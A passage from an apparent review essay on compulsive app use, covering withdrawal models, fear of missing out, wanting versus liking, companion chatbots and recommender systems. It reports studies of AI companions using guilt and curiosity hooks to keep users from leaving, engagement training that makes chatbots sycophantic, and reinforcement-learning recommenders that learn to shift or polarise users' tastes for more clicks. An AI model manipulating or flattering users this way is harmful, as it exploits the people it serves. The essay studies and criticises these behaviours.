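In the worked example, even occasional use leaves her worse off. One session gives her 5 units of pleasure, followed by an unpleasant after-reaction totaling 8 units. Spacing the sessions out doesn't help, because each one causes the same after-reaction.

Moderate use can be beneficial if a small after-reaction does disproportionately little harm. Suppose an after-reaction of size $b$ lowers her mood by $b^2/10$, so that her mood is $5-b^2/10$ when she uses the app and $-b^2/10$ when she abstains. Constant use still leaves her at −1.4. But if she uses the app at every third step, her mood averages about 0.95, which is higher than if she abstains completely or uses it at every second or every fourth step. Her average stays above zero if she uses the app three steps in four, but not four in five.

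*A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2024) builds a more detailed model of this kind. Hormesis means that a small dose helps and a large dose harms. In the model, each repetition of a behaviour feeds a fast pleasant process, which drains into a slower unpleasant one. The effect of each process on mood follows an S-shaped curve. The pleasant effect is larger at low rates of repetition, but the unpleasant effect overtakes it as the rate rises. The model therefore has a best rate and an upper limit beyond which the behaviour does more harm than good.

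Henry and colleagues want to use such limits to regulate AI systems, and their example is an AI that makes paperclips for an office of ten people. They adjusted the model until the best rate was 0.015 paperclips a minute, or about one an hour, and report an upper limit of 0.025. Their printed formula and settings give about 0.006 and 0.009 instead, and they didn't estimate the settings from data on people's moods, so the numbers are only an illustration. The model shows how a healthy limit on app use could arise but doesn't give its value.

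### Tapering

Gradu and Recht ask how someone can give up a drug with the smallest total dose while keeping their well-being above a chosen floor. They write well-being as

$$y_{t+1}=\sum_{k=0}^{t} g(k)\,u_{t-k}+y^{\text{nat}}_{t+1},$$

where $u_t$ is the dose at step $t$, $g(k)$ is the effect of a dose after a delay of $k$ steps, and $y^{\text{nat}}$ covers everything else. In an opponent process, $g$ is positive at first and then zero or negative. They also require a number $\alpha$ below 1 such that the benefit shrinks to at most $\alpha$ times its size at each step, while the later harm keeps at least that share. In other words, the benefit must fade at least as fast as the harm.

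Under these conditions, the best taper uses the smallest dose at each step that keeps the next mood at or above the floor, so the patient doesn't need to plan further ahead. If a plan included a larger dose, she could cut it by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and add $\alpha\varepsilon$ to the next dose. Her next mood would still be above the floor, her later moods would be no lower, and her total dose would be smaller.

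The worked example fits this model once we remove the masking and let her use the app for part of a session. Her mood is then $5u-b$, and a session of length $u$ adds $0.8u$ to the after-reaction. After long use, her mood is −3. If she can tolerate −4, the rule cuts her next session to 0.8 of its usual length, and session length reaches zero after 16 shortened sessions. Stopping at once would have lowered her mood to −8. If she can't tolerate anything worse than −3, the rule never shortens her sessions.

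Patients rarely know their own $g$, so Gradu and Recht propose a simpler method that adjusts the previous dose according to how far the patient's mood is above or below the floor. It requires only a rough estimate of a dose's immediate effect. In simulations, it maintained well-being better than fixed schedules with the same total dose. However, their simulations used invented drug responses and they have not tested the method on patients, so its value for quitting an app is even less certain.

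### Fear of missing out

Someone may also keep using an app because everyone she knows is on it and she worries that they are sharing news, jokes or plans without her. Like withdrawal, this fear of missing out makes abstaining unpleasant and so makes the app look valuable. But withdrawal comes from her own past use and fades if she stays away, while missing out results from other people's use and can continue as long as they stay. If everyone quit together, she would still go through withdrawal but would miss out on much less.

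Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, used this difference to measure the social cost. Let $u(1,X)$ be the value to a student of using a platform when a share $X$ of others use it, and $u(0,X)$ the value of staying off it. Then

$$\text{value of access}=u(1,X)-u(0,X),\qquad \text{value of its existence}=u(1,X)-u(0,0).$$

A student is in a collective trap if she would rather use the platform than be left out, but would prefer that nobody had it.

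The main analysis covered 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users at American colleges. The researchers first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. They then asked how much the student would need if all participating students at their university had been asked to deactivate too. Finally, each student chose between deactivating everyone's account, including their own, and leaving all accounts active. By attaching money to one option or the other, the researchers measured how much students would give up for their preferred outcome.

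| What would happen for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| The student quits alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The student quits after the others have been asked to | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| Everyone quits, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

In the final choice, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to leave. The averages imply that being the only one off TikTok is $79 worse than nobody having it, and the gap for Instagram is $53. Withdrawal can't easily explain these gaps, because the student stops using the platform in both cases. The Instagram result is less clear because the median user would have needed $10 to accept a shutdown.

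The researchers asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they still used it. Fear of missing out was the most common reason, given by 40% for TikTok and 76% for Instagram. Addiction came up in 33% of answers for TikTok and 11% for Instagram. Students placed a positive value on the existence of map apps, so respondents were not simply hostile to technology or confused by the questions.

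The dollar figures are still uncertain. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to join the deactivation study, and the sample was mostly female. The large-scale shutdown depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university, which never happened. Instagram participants put the chance of reaching that target at 45% on average, so many may have treated the last two questions as hypothetical. In a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the same economists add that older users and children may have different preferences.

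Donaldson (2026), in *How do social media platforms trap users in networks they would rather leave?*, describes a model by Akerlof, Holden and Thornton that produces a similar trap without any addiction. People who gain status from a platform join first, and others follow because the disadvantages of staying away become too great. The researchers compare it to a party that people don't want to attend but feel they must because others are going. A coordinated exit may not end the trap. In the middle row of the table, students still wanted money to quit after their classmates had been asked to quit too, perhaps because they would enjoy being among the few still on the app.

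### What happens when people stop

If ordinary users go through withdrawal, their mood should fall and their craving rise after they stop. Wadsley and Ihssen (2023), in *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects on mood*, argue that to count as withdrawal, the change should last at least several hours or days, because ending any pleasant activity can be briefly disappointing.

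The researchers asked 51 students to give up social networking sites for a week, and prompted them three times a day to rate their mood and craving. Average use fell from 208 minutes a day to 35. Craving didn't reliably change, and students worked no harder in a key-pressing task that earned them time on social media. Negative feelings and boredom fell slightly. Positive feelings also fell, from 48 to 45 on a 100-point scale, but that drop could have been due to chance. They fell further, to 41, once the students could use the sites again, whereas relief from withdrawal should have raised them. Use stayed below its original level, at 146 minutes a day, so there was no rebound.

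This is fairly weak evidence against withdrawal. Only seven students abstained completely, and the rest may have used the sites just enough to relieve any craving. The mood analysis included only the 35 students who answered enough prompts, and there was no comparison group. The researchers also excluded the day abstinence began, so they would have missed a slump that lasted only a few hours. But a slump that short would probably not sustain the cycle Solomon and Corbit describe.

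de Hesselle and Montag (2024), in *Effects of a 14-day social media abstinence on mental health and well-being*, did include a comparison group. They analysed 86 women, 51 of whom had been randomly assigned to remove social media apps from their phones for two weeks. Depression, anxiety and loneliness declined over the period in both groups, with no reliable difference between them. Without the comparison group, the decline would have looked like a benefit of abstaining. The researchers didn't check whether participants had removed the apps, however, or tell them to stay off social media on other devices.

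Some studies do find signs of withdrawal. Wadsley and Ihssen describe an earlier study by Stieger and Lewetz in which craving and boredom rose during a week without social media, and about 60% of participants lapsed at least once. Participants also felt more social pressure to use it, so their craving may partly have reflected what their friends were doing. The lapses are also weak evidence of addiction, since people often break resolutions about things they merely enjoy. And craving can grow without a drop in mood, as the theory of incentive sensitization holds.

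Meta-analyses find little sign that mood generally drops when people stop or restrict their social media use. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) combined ten studies with 4,674 participants and found no significant effect on positive feelings, negative feelings or life satisfaction. Burnell, Meter and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of social media restriction*, pooled randomized trials and found that well-being improved slightly, by about 0.17 standard deviations. Mood could still dip for the first day or two without showing up in these averages, and longer deactivation trials give more direct evidence about well-being. Still, the evidence doesn't support a lasting withdrawal state in ordinary users. It is less informative about the heaviest users, although in Wadsley and Ihssen's study people with more symptoms of problematic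 use didn't react worse to the restriction.

Abstinence studies also offer less evidence of a fear of missing out than the students' valuations do. In de Hesselle and Montag's trial, daily ratings of that fear didn't differ between the groups, even though the abstainers' friends presumably stayed online. In *Fear of Missing Out, Mental Wellbeing, and Social Connectedness*, a seven-day trial, the fear decreased during abstinence and people felt more connected. People may overestimate how left out they will feel, a possibility Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge, or they may cope well as long as they can still message their friends. The seven-day trial's report mentions an earlier study in which students gave up all media, including messaging, for 24 hours, and distress was the most common experience.

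## Wanting without liking

Someone may keep reopening an app that no longer gives her much pleasure, even if she feels fine without it. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) explain such behaviour by separating liking, the pleasure of an experience, from "wanting", the pull of a reward or of a cue that predicts it. The two usually go together. Robinson and Berridge use the quotation marks to distinguish "wanting" from everyday wanting, which involves a conscious goal, as when someone decides at breakfast to hear an album that evening. Reaching for an app at the sight of its icon, before deciding to open it, is closer to "wanting".

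Their theory holds that repeated, intermittent drug use sensitizes some people's dopamine systems, making them overreact to drug cues. Many users never become sensitized. In those who do, "wanting" grows stronger while liking declines or stays the same. The sensitization can last for years after the person stops using the drug.

The strongest evidence comes from animals. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in key reward areas never ate voluntarily, but they still licked their lips when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths. Other experimenters stimulated rats' amygdalas whenever the animals met an electrified rod. These rats kept returning to touch the rod, and even climbed a barrier to reach it, although the shocks stayed unpleasant.

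In a ten-year study that Robinson and Berridge cite, people who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. In another, cocaine users kept pressing one of two buttons for a dose so low that they took it for a placebo, and often insisted they had tried both buttons equally. Asking people what they want can therefore miss "wanting" altogether.

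Robinson and Berridge proposed the theory to explain drug addiction. They now believe that some people become sensitized to gambling, food or sex without taking drugs, because brain scans of compulsive gamblers and binge eaters show strong reactions to cues, like those of people addicted to drugs. This makes sensitization to an app plausible, but it is not direct evidence.

### Cues or distress

In an opponent process, people return to an activity to relieve a bad feeling. In incentive sensitization, a cue is enough, with no need for distress. As an illustration, let $w$ be the strength of the listener's "wanting", starting at zero:

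$$w_{t+1}=\begin{cases}w_t+0.1\,(10-w_t) & \text{if she uses the app}\\ w_t & \text{if she abstains}\end{cases}\qquad \text{urge}_t=c_t\,w_t.$$

Here $c_t$ is 1 when she meets a cue, such as a notification, and 0 otherwise. After 20 uses, $w$ is about 8.8. If she then abstains for 60 steps, she feels no urge until a notification arrives, and then the urge is the full 8.8. In the earlier example of withdrawal, the same break would shrink her after-reaction from 7 to about 0.01.

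Her enjoyment doesn't appear in this rule. If she opens the app whenever the urge exceeds 5, a notification alone will bring her back after seven uses, however dull the music. A far-sighted company would spend money on good music for the first seven sessions and on notifications after that. A myopic company wouldn't pay for the first seven if they lost money. The rule is an extreme case, since most people also consider whether they will enjoy themselves. For someone who isn't prone to sensitization, the 0.1 would be close to zero.

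People who complete detoxification often relapse long after withdrawal has ended, which favours the cue account. Robinson and Berridge also cite flight attendants who smoke, who typically feel no craving on a long flight until it is nearly over and they will soon be able to smoke. If withdrawal alone caused craving, it should grow throughout the flight. The opponent-process account would gain support if people mostly relapsed while they felt bad, and if relieving their distress without the drug ended the craving.

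Researchers could test the two accounts by studying people who are giving up an app and, for a random half of them, hiding its icon and blocking its notifications. If cues drive the urge, that half should feel it much less. If withdrawal drives it, both halves should be equally restless. The result could be mixed, because withdrawal can strengthen the reaction to cues.

### A month with a friendly chatbot

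*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looked for a split between wanting and liking in 3,534 British adults who talked to a chatbot. The researchers trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes a language model's replies warmer when added to its internal activations and colder when subtracted. They applied it at five strengths from −1 to +1, with 0 leaving the model unchanged. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed life experiences and showed interest in a continuing relationship.

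In the main trial, 2,028 people signed up to chat for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 people chatted once and answered a survey about a month later. The researchers randomly assigned each person a strength, a topic (personal matters or British politics) and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. The main trial gave these results on 100-point scales:

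| Outcome | Warm minus cold, on average | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The gap fell from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) | No reliable change |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warmth |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warmth |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Compared at the end |

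Appeal and attachment peaked at a warmth strength of about +0.5 and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 existing models on the same scale, and the median model released in 2025 scored +0.28, fairly close to the peak.

Warm chatbots left people in a slightly better mood after each conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month. They had no measurable effect on emotional health (0.00 ± 0.05 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). The narrow range for emotional health rules out all but a very small average benefit or harm over a month.

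Kirk and colleagues also classified participants by whether their liking and sadness at parting rose or fell. In 23% of participants, sadness rose while liking fell, which they call a signal of dependency. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one. Together with their odds ratio of 1.28, this implies rates of about 25% with warm chatbots and 21% with cold ones. The pattern was almost as common with cold chatbots, so warmth can't explain most cases.

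### What sadness at parting can show

The evidence that liking fell is modest. The gap in engagingness between the warm and cold chatbots narrowed, but about half of that change came from people rating the cold ones higher. Ratings of the warm ones fell by only about 3 points out of 100 and were still higher at the end.

The measure of wanting is a bigger problem, because it was a single weekly question about feeling sad that the conversations were finished. Sadness about a loss is a conscious feeling, and it resembles the distress of an opponent process more than a pull triggered by cues. Sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. By the trial's estimates, the gap in sadness between the warm and cold groups widened by less than 3 points from the first week to the last.

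A person could sensibly intend to seek AI companionship after a month of pleasant conversations. That intention is wanting in the everyday sense, so it doesn't establish wanting without liking. Attendance doesn't establish it either, because the researchers paid people to attend.

Kirk and colleagues included one behavioural test. At the end, participants could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as after a single session, though the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials. Goodbye rates did not differ reliably between warm and cold chatbots on average, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

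Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that novelty also fades and attachment also grows in a healthy friendship. They argue that in a good relationship, attachment deepens as the relationship matures and brings benefits. But their participants felt less understood as the weeks passed, and their health did not improve.

This is reasonable, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. People also felt less understood by the cold chatbots over time, and on average they felt more understood by the warm ones. A month of ten-minute chats with a human stranger might not improve anyone's depression or loneliness scores either, and the trial had no such comparison group.

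A better test of wanting is whether people keep using a product once nobody pays them to. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days with either the companion chatbot Replika or word games, then tracked continued use for four weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the word games were more habit-forming. This counts against the idea that artificial companionship is especially compelling, at least for people who didn't seek it out.

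### Goodbyes that keep people talking

Companion apps can also prolong use at the moment someone tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 200 farewells to each of six apps. In five of them, 37% of replies used an emotional tactic, such as guilt, a hint of something the user would miss, or a description of grabbing the user's arm. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never used such tactics.

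The researchers then tested five tactics on 1,161 people who had chatted with a companion for 15 minutes. After an ordinary goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. When the chatbot instead replied that it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four tactics also worked, but less well. The paper reports up to 14 times more engagement, a figure that is so high mainly because so few people write anything after an ordinary goodbye.

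The extra use did not come with more expected enjoyment. In a second experiment, people who received the "one more thing" message were more curious than those who received an ordinary goodbye, by 15 to 18 points out of 100. But both groups gave similar answers, averaging about 57, when asked whether continuing would be fun. People were describing how they felt just after the chatbot's reply, so their answers don't show whether they enjoyed the extra minute.

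Anger and politeness also kept people typing. Among those who wrote back after a manipulative farewell, 75% repeated that they were leaving. Sensitization isn't needed to explain these results, because the tactics worked in a first conversation, and they worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. The experimenters also chose when people said goodbye, so some participants may not have wanted to leave yet.

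In a final experiment, people read one of the farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The line about grabbing the user's arm raised the average rating from 46 to 74 out of 100. The "one more thing" line, which was the most effective at prolonging use, did not raise it. A company that tracked both session length and cancellations might therefore see no reason to remove that line. De Freitas (2026) adds in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a summary for a talk, that curiosity is less effective at keeping people talking when they perceive an intent to manipulate them.

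### Training on short-run approval

De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the apps' tactics came from developers' instructions or from training. Training could produce them if it rewarded replies that kept people talking. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that real conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. This correlation may arise because people who are already absorbed are more likely to flirt. If flirting does prolong conversations, a chatbot trained to prolong them would learn to flirt.

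*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained 15 successive versions of a social chatbot model for engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Paid annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The chatbot then learned to produce replies that the reward model scored highly. To select some training examples, the team also used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or write again within ten minutes.

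Each training step optimized a single reply, and the company judged each new version by a seven-day randomized test. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased engagement, one of them by 19.4% per active user. The exception, version 12, shows the danger of relying on predicted approval. The reward model scored its replies higher than its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, an unusually high share, but engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The seven-day test detected this drop but could not have detected a decline in appeal that took a month to appear, and the main measures of success did not include enjoyment.

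Training on approval can also make a chatbot sycophantic, so that it agrees with users or flatters them against good judgment. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how flaws in human feedback can lead a model to favour agreement over accuracy. According to *Position* (2026), OpenAI withdrew some overly flattering updates. In experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated a sycophantic chatbot's replies more highly, trusted it more and said they were more likely to return, but were less willing to repair the conflict they had discussed. Approval and intended use rose together here, so comparing wanting with liking would not have revealed the problem.

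The trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that a system learning from first-session ratings would correctly identify a warm chatbot as more engaging but would overvalue its warmth. The warm chatbot's advantage was 11 points in the first session, but it averaged 7.4 over the month and ended at 4. If warmth also made the chatbot worse in some other way, lowering its ratings by 6 points, first-session ratings would favour the warm version, but ratings from the twentieth session would favour the cold one.

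Learning from return visits avoids that error but can introduce another. Suppose a user's visits rise from three to five a week while her enjoyment of each falls from 8 units to 4. A system rewarded for visits would score this as an improvement, because engagement has risen by two thirds, even though her weekly enjoyment has fallen from 24 units to 20.

Long-term use does not prove that a product benefits its users. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier users tended to remain heavier users, and heavier use at the second survey was associated with slightly lower well-being, even after controlling for initial well-being. Spending less time with other people in person statistically explained most of this association. The second survey measured use, time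 with others and well-being at the same time, so unhappiness or isolation may have led people to use the app.

To separate wanting from liking, a platform could ask users for ratings after their first and twentieth sessions, and withhold notifications from a random group. If visits fell sharply in that group while ratings stayed the same, notifications would explain many of the visits. Some notifications might still be useful reminders of something people enjoy, so the platform would also need to ask users whether they were glad they came back.

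## When maximizing engagement means changing tastes

Even if a music app had a perfect record of its listener's tastes, the policy that maximizes her engagement might include jazz she doesn't yet enjoy. Each jazz track reduces her listening today, but hearing it may make her like jazz more than she has ever liked pop. Taste cultivation means showing a user items she doesn't yet prefer because exposure will make those items more engaging later. Higher engagement doesn't establish that this is good for her.

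### Cultivation, discovery and exploration

Two other processes can look like cultivation from outside. In exploration, the system plays jazz to find out how the listener reacts. Exploration has no value once the system has an accurate estimate of her tastes, whereas cultivation can be worthwhile even then. In discovery, she finds out that she liked jazz all along but had never tried it.

Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer who has fixed tastes $\beta$ but doesn't know them. Her enjoyment of a bundle $x_t$, which can be several goods or one good with several features, is

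$$u_t=\alpha+x_t^{\top}\beta+\varepsilon_t,$$

where $\alpha$ is a known baseline and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. She estimates $\beta$ by least squares, the standard method of fitting a line to data, from everything she has consumed so far. When a bundle turns out better than she expected, she revises her estimates for the features in it, and also for features she has usually met alongside them.

A provider can't alter $\beta$ but can steer what a user learns. Suppose she undervalues saxophones by 2 units and overvalues singers by 2. A track with equal amounts of both gives her, on average, the enjoyment she expected, so she learns nothing about either, however often the app plays it. Offering goods one at a time teaches her the most. A provider who doesn't know her errors can still slow her learning with bundles that repeat the dominant pattern of her past consumption, or speed it up by breaking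 up the usual combinations. Della Lena and colleagues note that her evaluations can be shifting and inconsistent, which psychologists often take as a sign that people make up their preferences as they go.

Their equation suggests a way to tell discovery from change. If she is discovering a taste for jazz, her average enjoyment of a track is the same at the first hearing as at the twentieth, but her expectation rises, so she presses play more often. If exposure is changing her taste, her enjoyment rises too. Clicks go up in both cases, so to tell them apart a platform would have to ask people how much they enjoyed each track after hearing it, and even then their expectations might affect their answers.

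### When the early loss pays off

As an illustration, suppose a familiar item produces 6 units of engagement every time a user sees it. A new item produces 2 at first, and each exposure closes a tenth of the gap between its current value and 9, so after $n$ exposures it produces $9-7(0.9)^n$.

Three quantities decide whether the new item is worth showing. Today's sacrifice $s$ is $6-2=4$, the eventual gain $G$ is $9-6=3$, and the exposure rate $\gamma$ is 0.1. Write $\delta$ for the discount factor. If the new item earned 9 from the start, its advantage would be $G$ at every step, worth $G/(1-\delta)$ in total. In fact it starts $s+G=7$ units short of that, and the shortfall shrinks by a tenth each time. Cultivation therefore pays if

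$$\frac{G}{1-\delta}-\frac{s+G}{1-(1-\gamma)\delta}>0,\qquad\text{which simplifies to}\qquad \delta>\frac{s}{s+\gamma G}.$$

Here the threshold is $4/4.3$, or about 0.93. Without discounting, the new item falls about 16 units behind over its first nine exposures, then catches up, and its total is ahead from the 21st.

How much patience this takes depends on how often the app shows the item. With one exposure a day, a factor of 0.93 makes engagement a month away worth about a ninth of today's. With twenty a day, it makes tomorrow's engagement worth a little under a quarter of today's. Few companies discount the future that steeply, but their software may. The two earlier recommenders that used factors of 0.9 and 0.4 per recommendation would never start.

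They might still finish what something else had started, because the sacrifice shrinks with each exposure.

| Earlier exposures | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement at the next showing | 2 | 3.33 | 4.87 | 5.65 | 6.29 |
| Discount factor needed to carry on | 0.93 | just under 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.54 | any |

If a friend plays her the item twice, the system with a factor of 0.9 starts showing it. After nine exposures, even a myopic system shows it, because it now gets more immediate engagement than the familiar item.

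Over-exposure can remove the gain. If tedium also subtracts a tenth of a unit for each earlier play, the new item peaks at only about 6.15, on the twentieth play. The company has lost 21 units by the time the new item overtakes the familiar one, and it regains about one before tedium pushes the new item back below the familiar one. A genre with thousands of tracks is therefore a better candidate for cultivation than a single song.

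Forgetting lowers the level the new item can reach. If her taste drifts back towards its starting point a tenth as fast as exposure builds it, the item levels off at about 8.4 instead of 9, and the threshold rises only slightly, to 0.94. If the two speeds are equal, the item never gets past 5.5 and cultivating her taste for it is never worthwhile.

The biggest factor is whether users leave. A constant chance of leaving works like extra discounting, so even a company that doesn't discount at all needs that chance to be below about 7% per step for cultivation to be worthwhile. The company does worse if the unfamiliar item itself drives users away. Suppose 10% of the remaining users quit each time an item earns less than 4. The new item earns less than that in each of its first four showings, so 34% of users leave. The rest eventually give almost 9 each, but that averages 5.9 per original user,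 less than the 6 the company was already getting, so no amount of patience makes cultivation worthwhile.

### Tastes that feed on themselves

In the illustration, exposure raises liking even for an item the user would rather not see. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, it does so only for items she already likes, and it pushes her away from the rest. A user's tastes $p_t$ and each item $q$ are vectors of length 1, so ratings $p_t^{\top}q$ lie between −1 and 1. After each recommendation,

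$$p_{t+1}\ \propto\ p_t+\eta\,(p_t^{\top}q)\,q,$$

rescaled to length 1, where $\eta$ is the user's susceptibility. With $\eta$ at 0.1, an item she rates at only 0.1 climbs to 0.56 after twenty showings and 0.90 after 32. An item she rates at −0.1 falls just as fast towards −1.

If the app keeps showing a user any item she rates above zero, she soon gives it near-maximal ratings. Over a long horizon, a company could therefore choose the item for another reason, such as its profit margin, and lose almost nothing in ratings. When many users with similar tastes keep seeing the same item close to those tastes, their tastes become identical, which Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

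Playing jazz to a listener who dislikes it therefore backfires, but the app can change her taste indirectly. If she starts at −0.1 on jazz and almost 1 on pop, the app can play the jazzy pop ballad at (0.6, 0.8), which she likes. By the third play, the ballad has pulled her just above zero on jazz, and from then on playing pure jazz pulls her further toward it. A recommender that never looks ahead could do this by accident.

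Dean and Morgenstern think high ratings are a poor goal because they are so easy to get here. They propose rewarding the system for keeping preferences unchanged, scoring each step by $p_t^{\top}p_0$, the match between the user's present and original tastes. Always showing the item nearest to her tastes doesn't keep them unchanged, because she drifts to that item and stays there. Suppose her tastes start midway between two items, 15 degrees from each. Showing only one of them lowers the score by about 0.03 at every step once her tastes have reached it.

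Showing each item half the time keeps her near the middle. In general, the designer picks probabilities $\alpha_i$ so that the matrix $\sum_i\alpha_i q_iq_i^{\top}$ has $p_0$ as its leading eigenvector, the direction the matrix stretches most. On average, each update multiplies her tastes by the identity plus $\eta$ times this matrix, which pulls them back towards $p_0$. The total loss then grows only logarithmically with time.

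The guarantee requires that her susceptibility decline with experience and that the catalogue contain suitable items around her tastes. An equal mix of pure jazz and pure pop would not keep the tastes of a listener who likes both in place, because that mix has no leading direction, so nothing pulls her tastes back when they shift at random. The system also has to learn her original tastes from her reactions to recommendations, even though each recommendation changes her tastes. A system designed to keep tastes fixed would also give little help to a listener who wants to broaden hers.

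### A recommender with momentum

In Curmei and colleagues' simulations, what they call a recommender with momentum achieved both higher ratings and more variety than softmax. It is a small change to softmax. It still favours items with high predicted ratings, but it excludes every item that doesn't point in the direction the user's tastes have just moved.

With fixed tastes, where softmax is already optimal, the restricted version did worse in their simulation. When mere exposure moves the user's taste a tenth of the way to each item shown, the restriction keeps her taste moving. In two dimensions, her taste circles the space of items. The app always shows her items close to her current taste, so she rates them highly. Over a long run her taste passes through much of the catalogue, so the record of what she consumed looks varied.

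The rule contains no forecast and no discount factor. Curmei and colleagues wrote it by hand to make a point about metrics, so it doesn't show that a learning system would find such a policy. They also warn that a real algorithm with the same effect could be much harder to recognize than theirs, whose workings are explicit.

### Systems that learned to shift simulated users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Micah Carroll and colleagues let a recommender learn its own policy. Their simulated users' tastes are represented as directions on a circle, all starting around 130 degrees. At each of ten steps, a user picks an item from a list, then adopts slightly more "convenient" tastes, ones she expects the feed to satisfy better. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

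The researchers trained a myopic system and a far-sighted one that used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method for maximizing a sum of rewards. They then trained both again with a penalty. The penalized systems earned extra reward for items that would also have suited the user's initial tastes, and for items suited to the tastes she would have developed under random recommendations.

| How users would rate what they chose | Myopic | Far-sighted | Myopic, penalized | Far-sighted, penalized |
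|---|---|---|---|---|
| By their tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By their initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By their tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted system gained 31% more engagement than the myopic one by moving users into one part of the circle. The items it led them to choose had no value under their original tastes. The myopic system moved users in the same direction, but less far.

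The penalty cuts the far-sighted system's engagement by 30%, to below that of the plain myopic system. Carroll and colleagues call this slightly lower, but a company would notice it. Their second yardstick, which treats drift under random recommendations as roughly natural, is also debatable, because under mere exposure a random feed isn't neutral if the catalogue leans one way.

A real company can't observe tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a neural network to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories. A penalized policy trained against this network did almost as well on the three measures combined as one trained on the true users (15.52 against 16.05). However, the network overestimated the combined score of the unpenalized far-sighted system, giving 8.91 when the true figure was 6.33. It also ranked the two penalized policies in the wrong order, but it still scored both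 well above the unpenalized ones, which may be enough to flag a harmful policy before launch.

These results say little about how often real systems shift tastes, because the researchers deliberately chose a setting in which doing so pays.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, distinguish between user tampering being learnable and a system exploiting it. User tampering is learnable if the system can raise its reward by changing the user's opinions. A system exploits it if, in at least one situation, its policy makes a different recommendation from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations did not affect opinions. The first condition is easy to meet for any far-sighted system rewarded for engagement.

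To look for the second, they simulated a feed that makes 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Five kinds of user start with different chances of clicking on articles from each source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Based on research on political polarization, they also assumed that an article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on her own side's articles later, up to a limit of 75%.

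Their learning algorithm settled on a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it worked out which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed her the other side's articles, which she rarely clicked. For the rest, it showed her articles from her own side, which she now clicked more often. It left centrists alone because nothing it did could polarize them, and it treated types of users absent from its training the same way. Unlike in the jazz case, the system shows users one thing to strengthen their taste for another.

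The recommender can get more clicks by changing the user's tastes. Showing the strongly left-wing user only left-wing articles would get 12 clicks over 30 recommendations. If eight right-wing articles were enough to bring her to the limit, the remaining 22 recommendations would get 16.5 clicks.

Yet a crude alternative, which recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most-clicked source, earned about as much. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the algorithm kept converging on the manipulative policy even though a cruder one worked about as well. But about a third of the random recommendations also came from the opposing side, so the alternative polarized users too, which weakens the comparison. A better baseline would be the one in their own definition, the policy the same algorithm learns when recommendations have no effect on opinions.

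### Cultivation without a plan

A system doesn't need to look ahead to change tastes. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, study a bandit that assumes tastes are fixed while its users drift towards whatever it shows. Both the system's estimate $\theta$ and the user's tastes $\psi$ change by smaller and smaller steps, so the researchers can replace the random process with differential equations for its average path. Where these come to rest,

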